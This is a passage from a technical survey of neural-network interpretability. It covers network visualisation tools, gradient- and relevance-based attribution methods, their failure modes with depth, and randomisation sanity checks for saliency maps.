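Within a layer, it clusters neurons that respond to similar classes of image. For each neuron n, it calculates the average activation on every class, which gives a list a_n = [a_n(c_1), …, a_n(c_m)] for m classes. A standard clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar lists. Each cluster appears as a rectangle filled with the image patches that activate its neurons most strongly, with larger patches for more important neurons. Users can switch to a grid that shows each neuron's average activation on each class. They can also drag a neuron to another cluster if the algorithm has misplaced it.

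CNNVis averages the positive and negative weights between two clusters separately, because in a single average, strong links of +0.8 and −0.8 would cancel to zero. It then looks for biclusters. A bicluster is a set of input clusters and a set of output clusters in which every input cluster has a similarly strong link to every output cluster. The program draws a small rectangle between the two sets and runs all their links through it, so three input clusters and four output clusters need seven lines instead of 12. The search starts with the strongest links, removes each bicluster it finds, and stops at a threshold. CNNVis hides weaker links unless the user asks for them.

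Liu and colleagues tested CNNVis on networks trained to classify the small CIFAR-10 images. One expert compared a base network of about a million parameters with shallower, deeper, wider and narrower versions.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Error | What the expert noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 11.33% | Each cluster in the top layer matched one class |
| Shallower | 7 | 11.94% | More top-layer clusters mixed classes |
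| Deeper | 20 | 14.77% | Several consecutive layers had almost only positive weights |
| Four times as wide | 10 | 12.33% | Several neurons in early layers detected nearly the same pattern |
| A quarter as wide | 10 | 17.39% | Some clusters in the last convolutional layer mixed trucks and cars |

The inputs to these layers are never negative, so with positive weights their weighted sum is never negative either, and max(0, x) leaves it unchanged. Several such layers in a row could therefore compute roughly what one layer could. The expert concluded that the deeper network had redundant layers. This is plausible, and the higher error resembles what He and colleagues found when they deepened plain networks. But the case study doesn't report removing the layers to see whether the error fell.

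In another case study, an expert had changed the base network's output function and its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Training then stalled. He coloured the links by how much their weights were changing and saw almost no change outside the top two layers. He then coloured them by the weights themselves and saw that most were negative. Negative weights on inputs that are never negative give negative sums, which max(0, x) turns into zero, and a neuron that outputs zero gets no updates from training. The share of neurons that output zero grew from the lower layers to the higher ones. He added batch normalisation, which rescales the sums so that they are no longer mostly negative, and the network trained to an average error of 9.43%.

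This is the most convincing of the CNNVis results, since the expert had already spent a long time printing out debugging data and had given up. But it isn't a controlled test. The expert's team had helped design the tool, and batch normalisation tends to make training easier anyway, so the successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis. The case studies are also limited in scale. Liu and colleagues refer to tens or hundreds of layers in their introduction, but the deepest network they report has 20 convolutional layers, or 70 if one counts every step the tool can display.

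### Reducing the 100-layer network

The same kind of reduction would make the 100-layer network drawable. Dividing its layers into 10 groups, showing one layer from each, and sorting that layer's 256 channels into 10 clusters would reduce the 25,600 channels to 100 nodes. Adjacent groups would have at most 10 × 10 = 100 links between them, so the 6.5 million links would become at most 900. If all 900 were present, they would still cross 9 × 45² = 18,225 times, which is why CNNVis also needs to bundle links and hide the weak ones.

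The reduction has a cost at each step:

- Ninety layers, with 23,040 channels, disappear from the overview. If the representative layers are numbers 10 and 20, a line between them stands for everything that layers 11 to 19 do in between, and no single weight in the network corresponds to it.
- Averages hide differences between individual images. A channel with an activation of 10 on half of all trucks and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with an activation of 5 on every truck, so they may end up in the same cluster although they respond to different things.
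- Hiding weak links assumes that they don't matter. A hundred weak links that all push in the same direction can outweigh one strong link.
- Links that skip over groups are missing from the count. If the network is densely connected, all 45 pairs of groups may have links, and the maximum rises from 900 to 4,500.

The averages are the biggest problem when explaining an unusual prediction. Disney World would be one image among thousands in the population network's training data and would barely change them. The network also outputs a number instead of a class, so the analyst would first have to invent classes, such as "dense city" and "farmland", and the clusters would depend on that choice.

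### Transformers and mixtures of experts

Stacking works well for transformers because they repeat the same block many times. CNNVis's method suits them less well, partly because a standard transformer has no pooling layers at which to divide the network. A language model also has many thousands of possible next tokens, so averaging by output class would give each neuron a list with one value for each token.

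Some newer displays teach the architecture instead of analysing a particular model. *CNN Explainer* (2020) does this for convolutional networks, and contrasts its audience of learners with the experts who use analysis tools. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does the same for transformers. Its web page runs GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 blocks, each containing 12 attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side). Users type a sentence and follow each token along bands of colour through the model to a list of likely next tokens. They can open a step to see its arithmetic, or change a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random.

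The page shows one of 144 block and head combinations at a time, with fading bands to suggest the rest. It reduces residual connections to thin lines because instructors advised that the details would overwhelm beginners. This is sensible for an introduction, but a learner may come away thinking that the blocks form a simple chain.

The tutorial does teach beginners how transformers work in general. Cho and colleagues divided 90 people with little knowledge of AI among the tutorial, a popular blog post and a popular video series. The tutorial's users answered 73.3% of seven quiz questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated their own understanding about as highly, despite scoring lower. The quiz came straight after the lesson and covered general points, such as why a model has several attention heads, but not how to explain a particular prediction.

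A mixture of experts is harder to draw, because each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, with about 770,000 possible links between adjacent layers. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, drew only the routes that tokens took. They followed 500 colons through the 48 layers, marked the top-ranked expert in each layer, and reordered the experts within layers to reduce crossings. The routes formed visibly different bundles for colons in Python code, colons that introduce a list or statement, and colons in times of day. All three panels of the figure use the same order of experts, so the differences between them come from the routes, not the layout.

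The drawing also suggested that routes through several layers are a better unit of analysis than single experts. Single experts handle unrelated tokens, so labelling each of the 6,144 boxes would not have helped much. In another model, tokens that followed the same route through nine middle layers tended to share a meaning, even across English, Chinese and Spanish. Ye and colleagues still had to simplify by ignoring every expert except the top-ranked one.

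*MixtureKit* (2025) provides a more interactive display for the same kind of model. The display combines the routers' weights over the full depth of the model, and users can narrow it to particular blocks. This helps developers find experts that receive almost no tokens, or a single expert that receives most of them.

Tutorials have given less attention to multimodal models, which combine text with images or sound. Cho and colleagues mention a tool for experts that shows how vision-language transformers relate words to images. They leave image, speech and multimodal versions of their own page to future work, although several participants asked for them.

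### One diagram for every prediction

Choo and Liu asked in 2018 for intuitive summaries of a large network's nodes, layers and connectivity. The folding tools now largely provide them for architectures that repeat a standard block. An engineer can open a model with thousands of operations, see that it consists of an input stage, a stack of identically wired blocks and an output stage, and find any operation in a few clicks. Irregular links are still hard to summarise, and so are links whose strength changes with the input, as in DeepSeek-V4. More importantly, drawing 100 blocks as one stack hides the differences in their weights, and after training the blocks may do quite different jobs.

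A structure diagram cannot explain why a network got one estimate wrong, because the diagram stays the same when the network's weights or input change. A population network has the same dataflow graph before training, when its estimates are meaningless, as it does afterward. A network of the same design that estimates crop yields could also have that graph. The graph is also the same for the Disney World image, where the population estimate is far too high, as for a town where the estimate is correct.

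Displays come closer to explaining a model when they include information that depends on its weights or input. CNNVis adds activations, and Ye and colleagues add routes. However, CNNVis shows averages over whole classes, and the routes show which experts handled a token but not what they contributed to the output.

A structure diagram is still useful for deciding where to measure. One user told Wongsuphasawat and colleagues that the graph helped to find the name of a tensor for further study. The analyst with the Disney World image can likewise use the diagram to pick a layer and record its activations. She needs other methods to find out whether the hotel roofs or the car parks raised the estimate.

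## Tracing a prediction back to the input

Most attribution methods for deep networks run the network forwards, record the activations, and then work backwards from the output to the pixels, one layer at a time. They differ in what they pass back. As the number of layers grows, the pixel scores can become noisier, and they can differ less from one output to another.

### Gradients and their averages

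The simplest score for an input element x_i is the gradient ∂f/∂x_i. In a network whose layers compute h_k = max(0, W_k h_{k−1}), the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as a product with one factor per layer:

∇f(x) = (W_1ᵀM_1)(W_2ᵀM_2) … (W_LᵀM_L) v

Here W_kᵀ is the layer's weight matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. M_k is a mask that blocks the signal at neurons that were inactive on this input, and v selects the output the user wants to explain. Many tools multiply the gradient by x_i so that the score estimates a contribution instead of a sensitivity.

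A gradient measures the effect of only a tiny change in the input, so it can miss an input element that matters a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve has flattened by x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. This problem, known as saturation, can occur in a network of any depth.

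Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline z, such as a black image, to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − z_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (z + t(x − z)) dt

In the example, it gives the full 0.993. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, used 50 steps, so each map required 50 gradient calculations. They also point out that, with a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − z_i = 0 and always scores zero, so dark objects tend to disappear from the map.

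SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the input with random noise ε_n added:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σ_n ∇f(x + ε_n), where ε_n has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

It is meant to remove noise from the map and does little about saturation. With σ = 0.1, it would raise the score in the example only from 0.034 to 0.038.

### Passing back relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the output instead of rates of change. It starts with the output value, which it calls relevance. Each neuron j then divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions z_ij = h_i w_ij, where h_i is the activation of input neuron i and w_ij is the weight of the link:

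R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε)] R_j

Except for what ε and the neurons' constant terms absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. The small number ε has the same sign as the sum and prevents division by nearly zero. For instance, if a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, their sum is 0.01, and without ε their shares would be 300 and −299.

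The several versions of LRP differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and its three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −3.

| Rule | How it divides the relevance | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (ε close to 0) | In proportion to the contributions | 3, 1, −3 |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | α times the share among positive contributions, minus β times the share among negative ones | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |
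| γ-rule with γ = 1 | In proportion, after multiplying positive contributions by 1 + γ | 1.2, 0.4, −0.6 |
| z⁺-rule | Among positive contributions only | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

Each row adds up to 1. The z⁺-rule is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and the γ-rule approaches it as γ grows. The scores get smaller and cancel less further down the table, which makes the maps look cleaner.

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input, as Integrated Gradients does, but it needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient at the input x with the slope between x and the reference x⁰, [f(x) − f(x⁰)] / (x − x⁰), and chains these slopes through the layers. For the saturating function, this slope is 0.993, while the gradient is 0.034. DeepLIFT also tracks positive and negative contributions separately.

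### Maps from activations and attention

Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks, traces a prediction back only to the last convolutional layer. For each channel k, it averages the gradient of the chosen output over all positions to get a weight a_k. The map is max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k), where A_k is the channel's grid of activations. The gradient passes through only the last few layers, so the earlier layers cannot corrupt it. However, the map has low resolution. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 use a 7 by 7 grid, so each score covers a 32 by 32 pixel block of a standard image, and a hotel roof may share a block with part of a car park.

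Attention rollout is a method for transformers. Entry (i, j) of a layer's attention matrix A_k is the weight with which position i draws on position j. Rollout multiplies these matrices, starting from the identity matrix:

Ã_k = A_k Ã_{k−1}

The usual version first averages A_k with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection. After the last layer, the row for the position that produces the output is the attribution map. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks and the values, the content that attention moves between positions. The formula also doesn't depend on which output is being explained, so the map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog".

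### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient changes from one input to the next. They built randomly weighted networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. An attribution map made from such a gradient could change completely after a change to the image too small to notice.

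Their explanation is based on the routes from input to output through the network. The gradient is a sum over the active routes, meaning those on which every neuron is active. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the neurons in each layer are active for each input, and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of one input's active routes that are also active for the other. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 24 layers.

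Residual connections help because the bypass is open for every input, but Balduzzi and colleagues proved that with these connections alone, the correlation at L layers is still only (3/4)^L, or about 0.001 at 24 layers. With batch normalisation added, it falls only as 1/√L, to roughly 0.2 at 24 layers. This is because the signal on the bypass grows as blocks add to it, while normalisation keeps the input to each block at a fixed scale, so later blocks change the total relatively little. Multiplying each block's output by 0.1 raises the predicted correlation at 100 layers from 0.1 to 0.7. Changes to the architecture can therefore largely remove the shattering that depth causes in plain networks.

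These theorems apply to random weights, before training. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fed CIFAR-10 images to convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers. The gradients of plain networks quickly lost their structure as depth increased, while those of a 50-layer residual network kept much of it. But the team expected shattering to decrease during training, and people normally explain trained networks.

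The evidence from trained networks is thinner:

- Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, showed a trained VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself.
- Goh and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients gave visibly speckled maps for a trained DenseNet with 121 layers, although that architecture links its layers densely. They suggest shattering as the cause.
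- Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, found pronounced noise in LRP maps of vision transformers, but none that was visible in those of large language models.

So noise survives training, including in networks with bypasses. But none of these studies varied depth while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show how fast noise grows with depth in a trained network. The comparison by Achtibat and colleagues suggests that depth is not the main factor among transformers. The standard vision transformer they tested has 12 blocks, while Llama 2, one of the language models they tested, has 32.

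### Maps that ignore the later layers

Rules that filter out negative relevance give cleaner maps, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that many of these rules produce almost the same map whichever class the user asks about.

For example, suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 0.6 of its relevance to the matching neuron in the previous layer and 0.4 to the other one. Each backward step then multiplies the relevance vector by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The relevance starts entirely on the first neuron, (1, 0), for one class and entirely on the second, (0, 1), for the other.

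| Layers passed | Scores for one class | Scores for the opposite class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.50016, 0.49984 | 0.49984, 0.50016 |

The gap between the two scores shrinks to a fifth of its size at every layer, so after five layers no one could tell the two classes' maps apart, even though the classes are opposites.

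Sixt and colleagues proved a general version. Under the z⁺-rule, the matrix for each layer has no negative entries. If a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices tends to a rank-1 matrix C, whose columns all point in the same direction. Such a matrix can be written C = cγᵀ, so for any starting vector v the result is Cv = c(γᵀv), which is the fixed pattern c multiplied by a number. Programs rescale a map before displaying it, so the number can visibly change only the map's sign. The later layers determine only v, so they lose their influence on the map, although they decide which class the network predicts.

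The proof is geometric. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives columns that are positive mixtures of the old ones, so they lie inside the cone. The cone gets narrower with each multiplication until only one direction is left. In simulations, it narrowed exponentially fast.

A bypass slows this down but doesn't stop it. If half of the relevance in the example skips each layer, the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its size per layer, and it takes 16 layers to shrink it as much as five did without the bypass. Convolutions also slow it down, because a small filter can mix relevance only between neighbouring positions.

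Sixt and colleagues tested eight families of methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the affected methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For example, when VGG-16 is given a picture of a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are indistinguishable by eye. The methods fell into the same two groups when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer.

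To observe the convergence, they also replaced the relevance at the final layer with random vectors and passed these back through the network in pairs. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A backward pass that preserved information should have kept them unrelated. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which in these networks is equivalent to the gradient times the input. The αβ-rule still converged at its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, even though it passes back some negative relevance. At α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but the maps became noisy.

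This fault worsens with depth, but it was already present in the six-layer network, where the median similarity under the z⁺-rule exceeded 0.999999. Using a moderately shallower model would therefore not help, but using another rule would.

DeepLIFT escapes because its two accounts exchange relevance. A negative weight turns negative relevance into positive relevance and the reverse:

r⁺ ← W⁺ᵀ r⁺ + W⁻ᵀ r⁻

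Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the exchange between positive and negative relevance from DeepLIFT, so that positive weights handled only positive relevance and negative weights only negative relevance. The altered DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the z⁺-rule, which is strong evidence for their explanation because only one thing changed. This description of DeepLIFT leaves out a mask for neurons whose activation did not rise above its reference value.

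They suggest that the fault went unnoticed because most benchmark images contain a single object, so a map that outlines the object looks right for any class. Similarly, a z⁺ map might outline the hotel roofs crisply for the Disney World analyst, but it might do so just as well if someone had retrained the last layers to estimate crop yields.

### Whether attention rollout converges too

Attention weights are never negative, so rollout also multiplies non-negative matrices and the cone argument applies to it. Because each row of an attention matrix adds up to 1, the rows of the product become alike. If every block had the matrix from the example, averaged with the identity, the weights after 12 blocks would be 0.501 and 0.499. The map would be nearly the same whichever position the user read it from, and the attention in later blocks would hardly affect it.

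This effect is more lopsided in language models that read from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If there are two tokens and the second divides its attention equally between them in every block, rollout with the residual correction gives the first token 99.99% of the weight after 32 blocks, whatever that token is. Achtibat and colleagues found that rollout ranked the tokens for Llama 2 worse than chance, which fits this argument but may have other causes.

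The product of attention matrices need not converge. If each position attended only to itself, or to exactly one other position, the product would keep all its information. The theorem also assumes that the matrices approach a limit, whereas attention varies between blocks and between inputs. Sixt and colleagues tested no transformers, so their results don't show how far rollout converges in a trained one. The more basic objection is that rollout ignores the choice of output at every layer, so it could not explain why the model preferred one class to another even if it never converged.

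### Averaging and mixed rules

The standard remedy for shattered gradients is to average the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Goh and colleagues explain why the amount of noise, σ, matters. A network built from max(0, x) is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient jumps at the borders between them. If σ is too small, the copies fall into too few regions for these jumps to average out, and if it is too large, the copies no longer resemble the original image. They found that choosing σ separately for each image improved the maps considerably.

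The error of an average falls as 1/√m with the number of copies m, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports times for one image on a vision transformer with 12 blocks, using one graphics processor:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.10 |
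| SmoothGrad with 50 copies | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP, with about 2,200 altered images | 6.71 |

A delay of about a second hardly matters for one photograph, but whenever an analyst selects a new cluster of 500 images in an interactive display, they wait more than nine minutes for it to redraw its maps, compared with less than one minute with LRP.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculated how many copies LRP needs. Under the z⁺-rule, each score is a share of the output between 0 and 1, regardless of the network's weights. By their formula, 185 copies guarantee under this rule that a score's average is within 0.1 of its true mean with 95% probability. This guarantee is loose, since the average pixel in a standard image has a share of only 1/50,176. With α = 2 and β = 1, the guaranteed range of scores quadruples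 with every layer, so the required number of copies soon becomes impractical.

The rule that is easiest to average is thus also the one that Sixt and colleagues found to converge fastest, and the two properties are related. Binder and colleagues note that bounds that don't depend on the weights help explain why LRP maps change so little when the weights are randomized. If maps are stable because the method hardly responds to the weights, their stability is a poor reason to trust them.

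Propagating negative relevance keeps the explanations for different classes distinct, but it may bring back the noise. Suppose the matrix in the example had rows (1.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 1.3). Each column still adds up to 1, so the total is conserved. But after five layers the scores for the first class are 5.74 and −4.74, and small differences at the top have grown tenfold. The γ-rule allows a compromise between blurring the classes and amplifying noise, and Achtibat and colleagues call the choice of γ crucial for vision transformers.

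Other researchers use different rules in different layers, often the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 this mixture made the map respond to the chosen class, but only by brightening or dimming whole areas. The fine detail stayed the same because convergence began as soon as the αβ-rule was applied. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem even at this coarse level. The network averages over all positions just before its output, so every position starts with the same relevance, and a few filters are enough to mix information across the 7-by-7 grid.

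Contrastive methods subtract the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. This makes the result more sensitive to class, but convergence has already removed most of the difference between classes. In the example, the two classes differ by 0.00032 after five layers, so the display has to magnify that difference about 3,000 times.

### Rules built for transformers

The original LRP had no suitable rules for some of the operations in transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward networks. Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP, which adds rules for three operations.

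**Softmax** turns a list of scores x_i into attention weights s_i that add up to 1. AttnLRP passes back

R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

where R′ is the relevance of the weights. Softmax gives equal weights even when all scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from any input, and a hidden constant term absorbs the matching relevance. For scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, 0.24 goes back to the first score and the constant term absorbs the rest.

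**Matrix multiplication** combines the attention weights A with the values V to give the output O = AV. Each entry of O is a sum of products A_ji V_ip. AttnLRP divides each entry's relevance among its products in proportion to their size, then splits each product's share equally between its two factors.

**Normalisation** divides each activation by a measure of how much the activations vary. AttnLRP treats this divisor as fixed and passes the relevance back unchanged, because a constant term would absorb almost all of the relevance under the ordinary LRP derivation.

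The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one gradient, and it also scores every neuron between the input and the output. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on Phi-1.5, a small language model, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responded to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron related to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. This is better evidence than a heatmap alone because it tests the scores by changing the model, but it is only one example.

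A drawback of the equal split is that the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with y = x_1 x_2 x_3. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, y = 24. If the program computes (x_1 x_2) x_3, the inputs get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x_1 (x_2 x_3), they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero reduces the output by 24. They also confirmed this dependence on two small attention networks that computed the same function in a different order. The correlation between the networks' AttnLRP maps was only 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients maps were identical, as they must be, because that method uses only the function's gradient.

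You et al. also compared AttnLRP with an older method, CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed and sends all relevance through the values. In a 12-block version of BERT, CP-LRP's relevance scores matched the effect of removing single tokens better than AttnLRP's did. The gain came mostly from dropping the softmax rule in the middle and later blocks. Achtibat et al. had found AttnLRP more faithful on other tests, so the better choice depends partly on how one measures faithfulness. CP-LRP also cannot show why the model attended to one token instead of another, because it assigns no relevance to the attention weights.

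Each new component of an architecture needs its own rule, and it is easy to overlook one. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignored positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order, and so lost some of the relevance they were supposed to conserve. The input-dependent mixing between layers in DeepSeek-V4 would presumably need another rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, a program that reduces this work. It follows the dataflow graph that software libraries already build to calculate gradients. Each operation passes its relevance on once it has received all of it, so developers can write rules for operations such as addition and multiplication instead of for whole architectures. This makes LRP easier to apply to a new model, but it doesn't determine which rule for multiplication is right.

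### Why modified rules draw recognisable pictures

The theorem by Sixt and colleagues covers rules that multiply non-negative matrices. It doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer. Yet Guided Backpropagation also gives nearly the same map when the later layers have random weights. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for both the matrix rules and Guided Backpropagation.

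Zheng and colleagues start from the fact that a neuron is active when its weights point roughly the same way as its input, so adding up the weights of the active neurons gives something that resembles the input. An ordinary gradient adds some of these weights and subtracts others, which destroys the resemblance. Rules that filter out negative values mostly add the weights, so the resemblance survives. For a network with one hidden layer, many neurons and random weights that favour no direction, they proved that the resulting map is approximately the input image. They also proved that a map which matches the activations of one layer will match the layer below better than a random signal would, so the resemblance can carry down through a deep network.

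On this account, randomising the later layers leaves the map unchanged because random weights preserve the map's resemblance to the input as well as trained ones do, or better. Maps from a trained VGG-16 resembled the input less than maps from one with random weights. The trained network's maps lost background such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of the main object, which makes them look like sensible explanations.

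Zheng and colleagues tested their account against that of Sixt and colleagues by deleting most of the weights instead of randomising them. If later layers had no influence on the map, deletion should make no difference either, but the maps lost much of their content. This counts against the simplest reading of the convergence result, though not decisively, because the theorem excludes matrices whose limit has a column of zeros, and heavy deletion may produce such columns. Zheng and colleagues' theorems also rest on conditions that trained networks meet only roughly, such as weights at right angles to each other. Both mechanisms may well be at work.

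The two accounts lead to similar practical advice. Zheng and colleagues think that a map of this kind shows which information in the image the network used, and that users should not read it as scores for and against a class. They use the map this way on an image of a magnifying glass that the network misclassified as a bathtub. When they started the backward pass from successive layers, colour and background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent.

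*Playing the Network Backward* describes the backward pass as a game in which two players, one representing positive contributions and the other negative ones, choose a route from the output back to the input. Both the gradient and the αβ-rule correspond to optimal play in versions of this game. In this account, information is lost in the attribution map, which records only how much weight arrives at each pixel, so many different sets of routes can produce the same map.

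In tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the distribution of routes changed sharply as soon as the last layer was randomized, even where the map kept much of its structure. The amount the routes changed for a given image was almost unrelated to the amount its map changed. A user who sees only the heatmap still cannot tell a trained network from a damaged one, but these results suggest that the backward pass contains information about the later layers that is lost in the final sum over routes.

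## Checking whether an attribution map reflects the model

A sharp heatmap over the hotel roofs is weak evidence that the population network used the roofs, because some methods produce nearly the same outline when most of the network's weights are random. Researchers have no correct map to compare it with, so they test for effects that should follow if the map is correct. It makes sense to start with tests that can rule out a method altogether and end with those that rely on people's expectations about where the evidence is.

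### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test. The analyst makes a map for one image, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and makes the map again. She then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until every layer is random. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change substantially. She can also randomise only one layer to see how much the map depends on it.

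Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They ran the same test on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using rank correlation, both with and without the signs of the scores. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and a measure that compares the maps' edges.

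The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed too.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1. One set of weights gives the gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and another gives (−0.1, 0.6, −0.5, 0.3). The products are (0, 0, 0.2, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.3). The nonzero values have opposite signs in the two products, but a display that ignores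 signs would highlight the two bright pixels in both cases.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some attribution maps. They traced the resemblance to convolution. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. That pattern is the same across a plain area such as sky and changes at an edge. A map can therefore outline an object neatly even when the network is untrained and has only one convolutional layer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that even SmoothGrad, which passes the test, becomes a noisy edge detector when the weights are random.

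A companion test randomises the data instead. The researchers shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of the properly trained network. The new network could only guess on unseen images, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it. The test is convincing but requires training a second model, which may be infeasible for a very large one.

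### The dispute over randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomisation test often disagreed with a test based on blurring parts of the image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the patches scored highest by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP affected the output more than blurring those scored highest by the gradient or Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test ranked the methods in roughly the reverse order.

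One cause is that noise gets an excellent score. The part of the SSIM formula that matters here is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within a patch of each map, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. Two identical maps give 1. Two unrelated maps have σ_AB = 0, so with variances of 1 and C = 0.01 they give 0.005. A method that drew random dots would therefore pass with almost the best possible score. Shattered gradients resemble random dots, so the test tends to favour methods that suffer from them, and this bias should grow with depth in plain networks. The analyst can partly guard against it by measuring how much the map changes when she leaves the weights alone and adds faint noise to the image. If that changes the map just as much, passing the test means little.

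Another cause is that a partly randomised network still has much in common with the original. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives input from two equally large groups of channels, one with activations ten times those of the other. If the weights are random and the strong group raises the neuron's sum, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of raising it more.

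Residual connections make randomisation tests even harder to interpret. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes were still strongly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map also hardly changed, which was the right result. In a residual network, high similarity after randomising a single layer may therefore show that the map is faithful.

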